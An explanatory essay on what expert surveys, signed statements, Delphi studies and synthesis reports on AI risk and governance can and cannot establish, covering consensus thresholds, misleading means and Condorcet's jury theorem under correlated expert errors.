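# What expert consensus can and cannot establish about AI risk and governance

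## What an expert consensus is and what it is used to show

Expert consensus is wide, though not necessarily complete, agreement on a stated claim among people who count as experts on it. Much of it since 2023 has concerned artificial intelligence. Researchers survey specialists about which risks are worst and which safeguards would help, campaigners collect signatures for short statements, and governments commission long reports from international teams of scientists. Politicians, companies and journalists then cite the results when arguing over what AI developers should be required to do.

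One claim in that argument is that developers should have outside auditors test a powerful AI model before they release it. If 90 of a panel's 100 members agree, some people conclude that the claim is true. Others conclude only that the panel believes it. Still others conclude that governments may impose audits on companies that don't want them.

The same agreement can serve as evidence that a claim is true, as a measure of the panel's shared judgment (what its members think, whether or not it is true), and as a ground for a political decision. A sceptic would check each use differently. To find out whether audits are worth doing, the sceptic would look at what audits have caught, what they have missed and what they cost. To find out whether the group really thinks they are, it makes more sense to look at the questionnaire and perhaps ask the hundred people again. Whether a government may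 impose audits depends on laws, elections and the rights of companies and the public. The political use therefore involves legitimacy, which gives a body the right to make decisions that bind others.

The example resembles a real survey. In spring 2023, for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 specialists how much they agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks; AGI labs are the companies trying to build it.) All but one agreed, somewhat or strongly. The paper includes all three uses. Schuett and colleagues report the figure as expert opinion, offer their findings as evidence for discussions about best practice, and suggest that British officials could use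 them to draft AI regulation.

A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reported a survey of 76 experts on whether such audits would effectively reduce risk in four areas: critical sectors such as infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Between 62% and 87% agreed, depending on the area. Both the sample and the wording differ from those of 2023, when agreement was nearly unanimous, so the gap can't be attributed to wording alone. The wording still matters, because someone can accept that audits reduce risk and still think that developers shouldn't have to pay for them. The headline "experts back audits" would cover both the claim that audits reduce risk and the claim that developers should pay for them.

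### Agreement between people and agreement as a group

The strictest definition of consensus requires complete agreement, so 90 experts out of 100 would not be enough. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller attributes this definition to Aviezer Tucker and rejects it. He doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has ever been complete. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but the rest teach it as fact and treat patients accordingly, and Miller thinks it fair to call that a consensus. The minimum level of agreement is a matter of convention, and many studies set a consensus threshold, a rule for declaring that the panel agrees.

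Other definitions also require the agreement to have the right cause. Rishi Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. (NeurIPS is the largest academic AI conference.) By that standard, the 90 panelists might not have a scientific consensus if they agree because they read the same few blog posts. Miller uses a separate term, knowledge-based consensus, for agreement that shared knowledge best explains. A definition without this requirement is convenient because people usually disagree about the cause.

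The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose account Miller adopts, distinguishes a group's agreement from agreement among its members. She thinks a group doesn't necessarily believe something when most of its members believe it and everyone in the group knows that most do. For example, two committees could have the same members. If those people discuss a question as committee A and settle on an answer, committee B may not have taken a view, even though it consists of the same people.

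On Gilbert's account, a group holds a position when its members have jointly committed to letting it stand as the group's position. They then reason from it when doing the group's work and defend it when they speak publicly for the group, but not every member has to believe it. Miller calls this attitude acceptance, which means choosing, sometimes for practical reasons, to take a claim for granted in reasoning. His example is eighteenth-century scientists who explained heat by a fluid called caloric. They all worked with caloric, though some thought it was real and others treated it as a useful device.

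A newspaper would probably use the word "consensus" for two different results from the audit panel. If 100 people fill in forms at home and 90 tick "agree", the result is 90 individual opinions and no group position. If the same 100 people meet, argue and issue a statement in favour of audits, they have taken a group position, but the number who privately believe it could be 100 or 55.

### Who counts as an expert

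There is no agreed list of the people who work in AI governance. Researchers can find doctors through a licensing register, and they can judge weather forecasters by scoring their forecasts against the weather. But AI governance has no licence, and many of its central claims concern events that haven't happened or policies that nobody has tried. Pew Research Center can weight its public surveys to match the known make-up of the US adult population, but it left the results of its survey of AI experts unweighted because it had no such description of them.

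Everyone who assembles an expert panel relies on proxies for expertise. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors, then organisations, then people within them, and judged people by their publications and roles. Uuk and colleagues looked for influential publications, leadership in professional bodies and participation in major AI conferences. Some panels let participants rate their own expertise, and others take nominees from governments. These methods are all reasonable, but they would select different people. For example, a well-published computer scientist would meet most of these criteria, while a civil servant who has spent ten years regulating medical software might meet only one or two.

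The experts' fields also matter, because judging the audit claim takes at least four kinds of knowledge. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether an auditor with a given level of access to a model would find a dangerous capability in it. Estimating how likely serious harm is without audits, and how much audits would reduce that likelihood, takes forecasting skill, which people can have without ever having trained a model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the monthly surveys behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), separates "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, from its scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Lawyers can assess whether existing statutes let a regulator demand an audit, and who is liable when the auditor misses something. Policy specialists can assess whether enough competent auditors exist, who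 would pay them, and how companies would try to get round the rule.

Uuk and colleagues say their survey assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the audits themselves, but it treats most of the legal and policy problems as solved. A question that asks only whether something should be done leaves those problems in, so most panelists answer at least part of it from outside their expertise.

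### Four ways of producing agreement

The simplest way to get a consensus figure is a one-round survey, in which researchers write the statements, send them out once and count the answers. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people to rate 50 statements on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with an "I don't know" option. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Respondents could propose missing practices at the end, but they could not reword the statements, and nobody asked them for their reasons. The result is a set of individual opinions, which respondents may not have formed in isolation, since 21 of the people invited met at an online workshop on the same subject while the survey was still open.

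A Delphi study surveys the same experts over several rounds and sends them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts stay anonymous, give reasons for their ratings, and may revise them after reading the summary. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can resolve disputes that arose only because two people read a definition differently. The result is still a count of individual opinions, but the experts knew roughly what the others thought, so 90% agreement after a third round is a different finding from 90% in the first. Organisers who don't want convergence can run a policy Delphi, which uses the same method to map the range of positions and the arguments for each.

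With a signed statement, the organisers fix the text and people choose whether to sign it. The best-known AI example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so people with very different estimates of the danger could sign it. It also proposes no policy, so it doesn't show whether the signatories support audits, for example. The Center grouped the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in the first group and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, in the second.

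One of the Center for AI Safety's stated aims was to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures take the gravest risks seriously. Under the adding-up definition, people also come to know what the others think, which doesn't happen in a survey of strangers until someone publishes the results. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes a larger claim, that the signatories are a "historic coalition" that establishes extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. That is a claim about the world as well as about the signatories. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact but had no way to record disagreement. Apart from a remark that Meta's leaders had not signed, a reader can't distinguish people who refused to sign from those who never heard of the statement.

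The slowest route is a report that a group drafts or negotiates, where people who object to a sentence can try to change it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the usual model. Bommasani describes how its authors seek agreement through repeated discussion instead of a vote, and where they can't reach it, express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihoods.

The nearest AI equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, of whom just over 30 wrote the text. Outside specialists, senior advisers, company and civil-society reviewers, and a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, and the writers took up comments where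 they thought it appropriate. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the project, has ultimate responsibility for the text. The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required the first edition's writers to state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair decided any point the nominees could not settle, and those who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or appendix.

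Bengio and colleagues describe the Safety Report as a synthesis of existing research. They make no specific policy recommendations and warn that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. On Gilbert's account, members of a group have a duty to defend its position publicly, but this disclaimer frees everyone involved from that duty. Saying that 100 experts agree with the report would therefore claim more than Bengio and colleagues do. Bommasani also distinguishes synthesising evidence from forming a consensus. Before the United Nations set up its scientific panel on AI, he called the Safety Report the best example of synthesis and found no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy.

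*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents points of broad agreement about which technical research matters most, and states that it is "not a policy document". For example, it lists secure facilities for outside testing of models among its priorities but does not address whether governments should make developers use them. The draft began as a synthesis of research proposals from the Safety Report and other priority lists. It went to a 14-member steering committee and to everyone at a conference in Singapore in May 2026, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all as individuals and not on behalf of their employers.

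A consensus document can also be used simply to show that experts agree. When the first edition came out in 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist who contributed to it, told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit had given people the false impression that there was no agreement about AI safety. He said Singapore's government "was clever to say yes, there is an agreement".

These four documents draw on overlapping groups of people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Bengio both signed the extinction statement and sit on the Singapore steering committee. Russell also answered the survey by Schuett and colleagues and is a senior adviser to the Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Citing the documents as four separate consensuses counts some of the same people several times.

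## What a consensus figure measures

A figure like "90% agree" depends on who the experts are, what the organisers showed them before asking again, and how the study defines agreement. Delphi studies have had these problems since the 1950s, and the 2026 study of 272 AI experts has them too.

### How a Delphi study runs

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early exercise in which the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further rounds of questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether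 the narrower range was any closer to the truth.

In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) said the method aimed to get "the most reliable opinion consensus" from a group. In the classic procedure, experts see a summary between rounds that gives the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and the interquartile range (the range that holds the middle half of the answers). In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer (1967, as Helmer-Hirschberg) described a version with four questionnaires, in which people outside the middle half had to either defend their answer or reconsider it.

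Dalkey (1969) explained the purpose of each part of the design in *The Delphi Method*. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people, since those who talk most in a meeting do not always know the most. Written feedback cuts out talk that is more about the group's own affairs than about the question. The organisers define the group's answer as a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so the group can have an answer without anyone having to give in. A wide spread of answers at the end is therefore a legitimate result of a Delphi study.

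The organisers also need a rule for stopping. They can fix the number of rounds in advance or continue until the answers stop changing much. A panel can still disagree when its answers are stable, for example if it splits evenly two rounds in a row. Most studies stopped after three or four rounds, and some specialists thought two were often enough.

Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that each expert would soon have a console connected to a computer, which would calculate the group's response and send it back. The modern version is an online survey, which Saeri and colleagues ran on Qualtrics in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before revising, experts could see a histogram of the panel's ratings and read other people's anonymous comments. A short summary appeared above the comments, labelled "AI-generated" in the published example. Each expert's earlier answers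 were already filled in, so keeping a rating took no effort. That probably made experts a little less likely to change their ratings than in a paper Delphi, where they had to write an answer every time. It also means that an expert who left a rating unchanged could have reconsidered it or just scrolled past.

### Why answers converge

Agreement on an expert panel can rise because members hear a good argument and revise their answers. It can also rise because members change answers that look odd beside everyone else's, or because people who disagree stop taking part. A rise in agreement does not show which of these happened.

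Dalkey and his team tested whether convergence brought people closer to the truth. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer almanac questions, such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the team could check. Guesses at the same number often differed by a factor of 10,000. The students then saw the median and quartiles of the group's guesses and guessed again.

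The spread of answers shrank a great deal, and accuracy improved a little. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and didn't move on 80. Dalkey found that people changed their guesses partly because of their distance from the true answer, but that the "pull of the median" was much stronger. For a given spread of answers, the group's average error was larger in the second round than in the first, so readers should be more careful about treating a narrow range as a sign of accuracy in a late round than in an early one.

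Drifting towards the middle could still improve accuracy because, according to Dalkey, the students who kept their answers tended to be closer to the truth than those who changed them. Suppose the true number is 100. Five people who guess 120 on average keep their answers, and five who guess 300 on average are willing to change theirs, so the group's mean is 210. If the second five move down to 250 just because the group's mean is 210, the mean falls to 185. The group has become more accurate without anyone learning anything about telephones. This effect didn't account for all of the improvement Dalkey measured, and he suspected that a second look also brought out some knowledge that people hadn't used the first time.

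The mechanism works only if the stubborn people are the well-informed ones. That's plausible for almanac questions, because someone who half remembers the figure has a reason not to change their answer. It is less obvious when people hold firm out of temperament or because they have spent years defending a position in public.

Dalkey also tested whether sharing reasons helps. In one experiment, students whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the earlier answers had to give their reasons, and the whole group read a summary of them. A control group saw only the numbers. The reasons did not improve accuracy. I wouldn't generalise far from one experiment with twenty questions about almanac figures, which leave little to argue about.

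Five years later another RAND researcher, Harold Sackman, attacked the whole method. His main complaint, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), was that only the first round collects independent opinions. After that, he argued, panelists know which answer the organisers will treat as correct, and even the stubborn ones tend to give in to spare everyone another tedious round. He compared the process to a 1936 experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who sat people in a dark room with a single fixed point of light, which seems to drift in the dark. People who first judged the movement alone gave different answers, but they soon settled on a common figure once they heard each other's estimates.

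Sackman also doubted that panelists think very hard. When he took part in a Delphi study for Bell Canada, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each. He told the director he had no confidence in the answers. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that governments and companies should drop it until somebody showed that it worked.

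That claim goes further than the evidence. Sherif's subjects had no relevant knowledge, whereas Dalkey's students had some, and their medians improved more often than they got worse. Sackman also offered little direct evidence that holdouts give in from boredom. But his comparison with the dark room is more apt when people know less, and Saeri and colleagues themselves point out that several AI risks have no historical record on which to base an initial estimate.

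Dropout can change the level of agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 experts support a measure in the first round, and 20 of the 30 opponents then leave. Support among those remaining is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, which clears an 80% threshold. In the AI study, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. This could have pushed agreement up or down, depending on who left. Comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the experts who stayed would show whether it did.

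The supplement to the AI study includes experts' comments on changes between rounds, and some describe being persuaded. One expert raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' comments, because students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools now and student records are sensitive. Another moved towards a higher severity rating for competition between developers after coming to think that many bad outcomes start with companies cutting corners. Others kept their ratings. One, who thought everybody in the AI industry was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". At least one expert moved away from the panel, raising several ratings because the group seemed to be playing the problem down.

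So reasons changed some minds, but the comments can't establish how many. Saeri and colleagues picked three to five per risk for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, and people who write comments are probably more likely to have a reason to give. A count of the ratings that changed in each round, and in which direction, would be much more informative, but it wouldn't fully separate persuasion from conformity, since both move people towards the median.

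### What the 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues took their list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The risks range from discrimination and loss of privacy to cyberattacks and AI systems pursuing their own goals. The panel had 272 experts, but except in one question, they rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. The number of raters therefore varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks and 120 for dangerous capabilities. No probability in the study comes from all 272 experts.

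For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with governments and organisations making cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

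Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 12.8% for false information. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. Adding these figures would not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, because the same disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for that probability.

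This result, the study's best known, is not a consensus finding. Saeri and colleagues applied their consensus threshold only to the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. They considered such thresholds unsuitable for probability distributions and reported means instead, which is defensible. They also describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophe.

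The warning is easy to miss in the public version. The study's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says in its headline that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and uses the word "mean" for these probabilities only in the chart captions. A companion page, MIT's *Delphi findings*, describes a chart of the severity ratings as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". But the experts divided 100 points among the severity levels instead of choosing one, so a value of 21.5% means that they put an average of 21.5 points on catastrophe. A reader who took it as a share of people would wrongly conclude that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe and the rest don't.

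### Why the mean can mislead

Suppose 80 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and 20 put it at 45%. The median is 2%, but the mean is (80 × 2 + 20 × 45) ÷ 100, or 10.6%. Based on the mean, this risk would be listed among those with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, even though four in five experts put the chance at 2% and none put it near 10%. The mean would be the same if all 100 experts had said 10.6%.

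The real answers were certainly lopsided in some cases. For dangerous capabilities, the published 95% confidence interval around the mean of 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. With 120 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation (how far individual answers typically lie from the mean) of about 26 percentage points, or about 24 after allowing for dropouts. Both figures exceed the mean. Since nobody can give a probability below zero, this is possible only if some experts gave more than twice the mean, or more than 43%. Most of the others must then have been well below 43%, and the median was probably lower than 21.5%.

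Individual comments show the same thing. One expert put 40% on catastrophe from governance failure, against a panel mean somewhere between 14% and 17%. On the welfare of AI systems, another expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk was nothing, yet the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 5% there too. (Many experts found that question hard to interpret, and Saeri and colleagues advise against reading much into it.)

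A policymaker who has no idea which experts to believe, and gives each of them equal weight, should still use the mean as the probability. In the example, a one-in-five chance of having picked an expert who says 45% is serious. The median ignores it, and would stay at 2% even if those 20 people said 95%. But "experts think the chance is about 10%" is a claim about what people believe, and the mean is a poor guide to that. Giving the mean, the median and the share of experts above 10% would take one line and show readers whether the experts share a worry or are split.

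The question open to all 272 experts shows more directly how much they agreed on priorities. Each could pick up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns for the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so the top concern received roughly twice the share expected by chance. Almost three-quarters of the panel still left it out. Saeri and colleagues call this "dispersion rather than consensus". The order also differs from the severity ranking, with overreliance on AI eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity, perhaps because people were now judging risks outside their own field.

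### How the threshold decides

When a study uses a threshold, the choice of rule can determine whether the same answers count as consensus or disagreement. For example, suppose that of 100 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, 10 are 3s, 45 are 4s and 45 are 5s. A common rule requires 80% of ratings to be 4 or 5. Here 90% are, so this counts as strong consensus.

In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of ratings lying within one point of the median and more than 60% lying exactly on it. The median of these ratings is 4. All 100 lie within one point of it, which meets the first condition, but only 45 are exactly on it, so there is no consensus. The panel clearly leans towards the top of the scale but is split between "high" and "extreme".

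The study is not consistent about its own rule. The results section and the chart captions give only the condition about 90% of ratings lying within one point of the median, which this example meets. The supplement adds a requirement of more than 50% on the median, where the methods section has more than 60%. A few invented panels show how much depends on the wording:

| 100 ratings | 80% in the top two | 90% within one point of the median | The same, and over 50% on the median | The same, and over 60% on the median |
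|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 3, 45 of 4, 45 of 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5 of 3, 55 of 4, 40 of 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 of 2, 65 of 3, 15 of 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel in the bottom row agrees closely that the answer is "moderate", but a top-two rule can never count that as consensus. A top-two rule measures whether people lean the same way, which suits a question such as whether governments should require audits, while a median-based rule measures whether they gave nearly the same answer. Neither is better in general, but readers need to know which rule was used to determine consensus, and ideally see the full distribution of answers.

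In a small panel, consensus depends partly on chance, because one person can decide whether a rating passes. With 34 raters, 31 within one point of the median is 91% and passes, while 30 is 88% and fails. The consensus rate also varies with where the median falls on the scale. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The one-point margin can't explain this difference, because it covers three of the five possible ratings around a median of 3 and only two around a median of 5. The scale's upper limit might explain part of it, since anyone who would have rated higher than 5 had to choose 5.

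### What the panel's answers do establish

Saeri and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from the answers they had and seeing how much the mean varied. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a similar panel could easily have produced a mean below 10%. The interval doesn't measure how accurate the experts are, because an error they all shared would leave it just as narrow.

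The wording also limits the result. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap, and an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both, so the half-point difference between their means is no basis for ranking them. Saeri and colleagues note that small changes to the definition of catastrophe could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The paper came out in June 2026, but it reports what the experts thought in autumn 2025 about the period to 2030.

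Within those limits, some findings are solid. The same experts judged both scenarios, so the differences between scenarios don't come from using different panels. Expected severity was lower with pragmatic mitigations for all 24 risks, and each difference was statistically significant. For dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to about 12%. In autumn 2025, this panel thought pragmatic mitigations would help with every risk but leave a substantial chance of catastrophe for several.

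## When agreement is evidence that a claim is true

A panel's agreement gives other people reason to believe a claim only if its members would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. The greater that difference in likelihood, the stronger the reason.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. A reader starts with the odds that the claim is true, before hearing from the experts. The reader then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the experts' answers if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same answers if it is false:

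odds after = odds before × P(answers if true) ÷ P(answers if false)

Suppose ten experts judge whether a new safety test catches dangerous models. Each has a 70% chance of giving the right answer, whether that is yes or no, and they judge independently. Nine say yes and one says no. A yes has a probability of 0.7 if the test works and 0.3 if it doesn't, so each yes multiplies the odds that the test works by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The no cancels one yes, so the ten answers together multiply the odds by 2.33 eight times, or by about 880. Someone who gave the test a 10% chance of working (odds of 1 to 9) should now put it at 99%, while someone who started at 0.1% should only go up to 47%.

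If all ten experts take their answer from the same blog post, whose author is right 70% of the time, and one of them ticks "no" by accident, the survey contains only one judgment. That judgment raises the odds 2.3-fold, so a 10% chance that the claim is true becomes about 21%. If the tenth expert had never read the post and had reached "no" alone, with the same 70% accuracy, the two judgments would cancel out and the chance would stay at 10%. In all three cases, it would be accurate to report that nine in ten experts agree.

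When experts are independent and equally accurate, only the margin between yes and no votes affects how much their vote should change the odds that a claim is true. If each expert is right 70% of the time, a vote of 54 to 46 should raise the odds 880-fold, just as a vote of 9 to 1 does. That result looks absurd because the assumptions don't fit the vote. A hundred such experts would almost never split 54 to 46, because about 70 of them would be on the same side. Such a split is a reason to doubt the 70% figure or the experts' independence before calculating the odds.

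The example also assumes that the experts are as good at rejecting false claims as at accepting true ones. Some panels might approve of almost any safeguard. If each member says yes to 95% of useful safeguards and to 90% of useless ones, nine yeses and one no multiply the odds that a safeguard is useful by (0.95 ÷ 0.90)⁹ × (0.05 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.81. Support from nine experts in ten then makes the safeguard slightly less likely to be useful, because the one refusal is stronger evidence than the nine approvals combined. Miller recounts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's general rule that a second person's agreement counts only to the extent that the person is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a guru's followers add no evidence to the guru's own opinion if they would agree with it either way.

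### Condorcet's theorem and its premises

The best-known argument for trusting large groups is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. It concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

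If three voters are each right two times in three, the majority is right when exactly two of them are right (a probability of 12/27) or when all three are (8/27). That adds up to 20/27, or 74%, compared with 67% for one voter. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and a bigger group would do even worse.

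The value of expert agreement as evidence depends largely on whether the experts do better than chance on the kind of question being asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people may well be right more often than not across all the questions they face and still be wrong more often than not on a particular kind, such as trials where the witnesses seem honest but lie. An AI researcher probably does better than chance on most questions about how models behave, but nobody can check whether the same researcher does so on how governments will respond to machines that don't exist yet.

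A majority vote can also be less accurate than its most competent voter. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. Adding people whose expertise is further from the subject can therefore make a panel less accurate.

Independence is the premise that real panels are most likely to violate. An anonymous questionnaire stops experts from copying each other's answers, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because the same causes can act on all of them. The encyclopedia lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and noise or heat in the room as common causes. AI specialists read many of the same papers and test results, so a flaw in an influential test can lead experts who have never met to make the same mistake.

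Following someone else's lead doesn't always destroy independence, though. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) describes a case with an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters who each agree with the leader 60% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right together 36% of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. In the paper's comparison case, where nobody defers, the voters are right only 55% of the time, so deferring to a better-informed person made them more accurate while their votes remained independent of each other.

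The condition for this is hard to meet. When the leader and voters all beat a coin toss, deference is sure to leave independence intact only if voters are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Someone who agrees with a 70%-accurate leader on a random seven questions in ten, and disagrees on the rest, will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), well short of the 70% needed. To do better, the follower has to recognise when the leader is wrong. Estlund's example also relies on two opposite patterns happening to cancel out. When the leader is right, the two voters tend to err on different questions, and when the leader is wrong, they are always right or wrong together. The example proves that independence can survive deference, but it gives no reason to expect this on a real panel.

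Shared evidence limits how reliable a majority can be, however large the group. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, the probability that the majority is correct approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which is typically below 1. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann later extended the reasoning to common causes in general. In their theorem, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but even a very large group can be wrong.

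In a hypothetical field, the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each expert answers those correctly 75% of the time. On the other 20%, the evidence is misleading, and each expert is right only 30% of the time. Each expert is therefore right 66% of the time overall. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that figure would suggest that a majority of 101 experts is right more than 99.9% of the time. But the majority is nearly always right on the first group of questions and nearly always wrong on the second, so it is right about 80% of the time. Adding a thousand experts would leave the majority's accuracy at about 80%, but better evidence on the misleading questions would raise it.

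### How many independent experts a panel is worth

A standard formula converts a panel whose members share errors into an equivalent number of independent experts. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance v (the average squared error, if nobody is biased), and the errors of any two experts have a correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the panel's average is then v × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives m, the effective number of independent estimates:

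effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 84 | 84 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

However large a panel is, its effective number of independent experts can't exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation between them. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. In the AI Delphi study, 84 of the 272 experts rated weapons and cyberattacks. If r was 0.1 or higher, having all 272 rate them would have added the equivalent of less than one independent expert. Organisers would get more information from a panel by looking for people whose errors have different causes.

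The columns are illustrative, because nobody knows r for AI experts. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, so that we can tell when experts are wrong. Researchers can do this for AI systems that grade other systems' work, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) defines their error correlations on a set of questions with trusted answers. No such set exists for the probability of a catastrophe by 2030. Resolved forecasting questions could give a rough idea of r, but experts who make separate mistakes about next year's benchmark scores might still make the same mistake about loss of control. How often experts agree can't replace r either, because experts also agree when they are both right, as two good weather forecasters are on most days.

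The effective number describes how precise a panel's average is, but it doesn't determine how often the panel's majority is right. In the invented field above, the correlation between two experts' errors is about 0.14, and the majority is right 80% of the time. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) analyses a different arrangement, in which all the experts copy one common answer on some questions and judge independently on the rest. If 101 experts, each right 66% of the time, copy a common answer on 14% of questions, the correlation is the same, but the majority is right about 95% of the time. Whether experts occasionally share a source or share evidence that is sometimes misleading can therefore affect how often the majority is right, and a single correlation can't distinguish the two.

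Dependence between experts' judgments most weakens the intuition that so many people can't all be wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determine who is right, this rises to one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 it rises to about one in 70.

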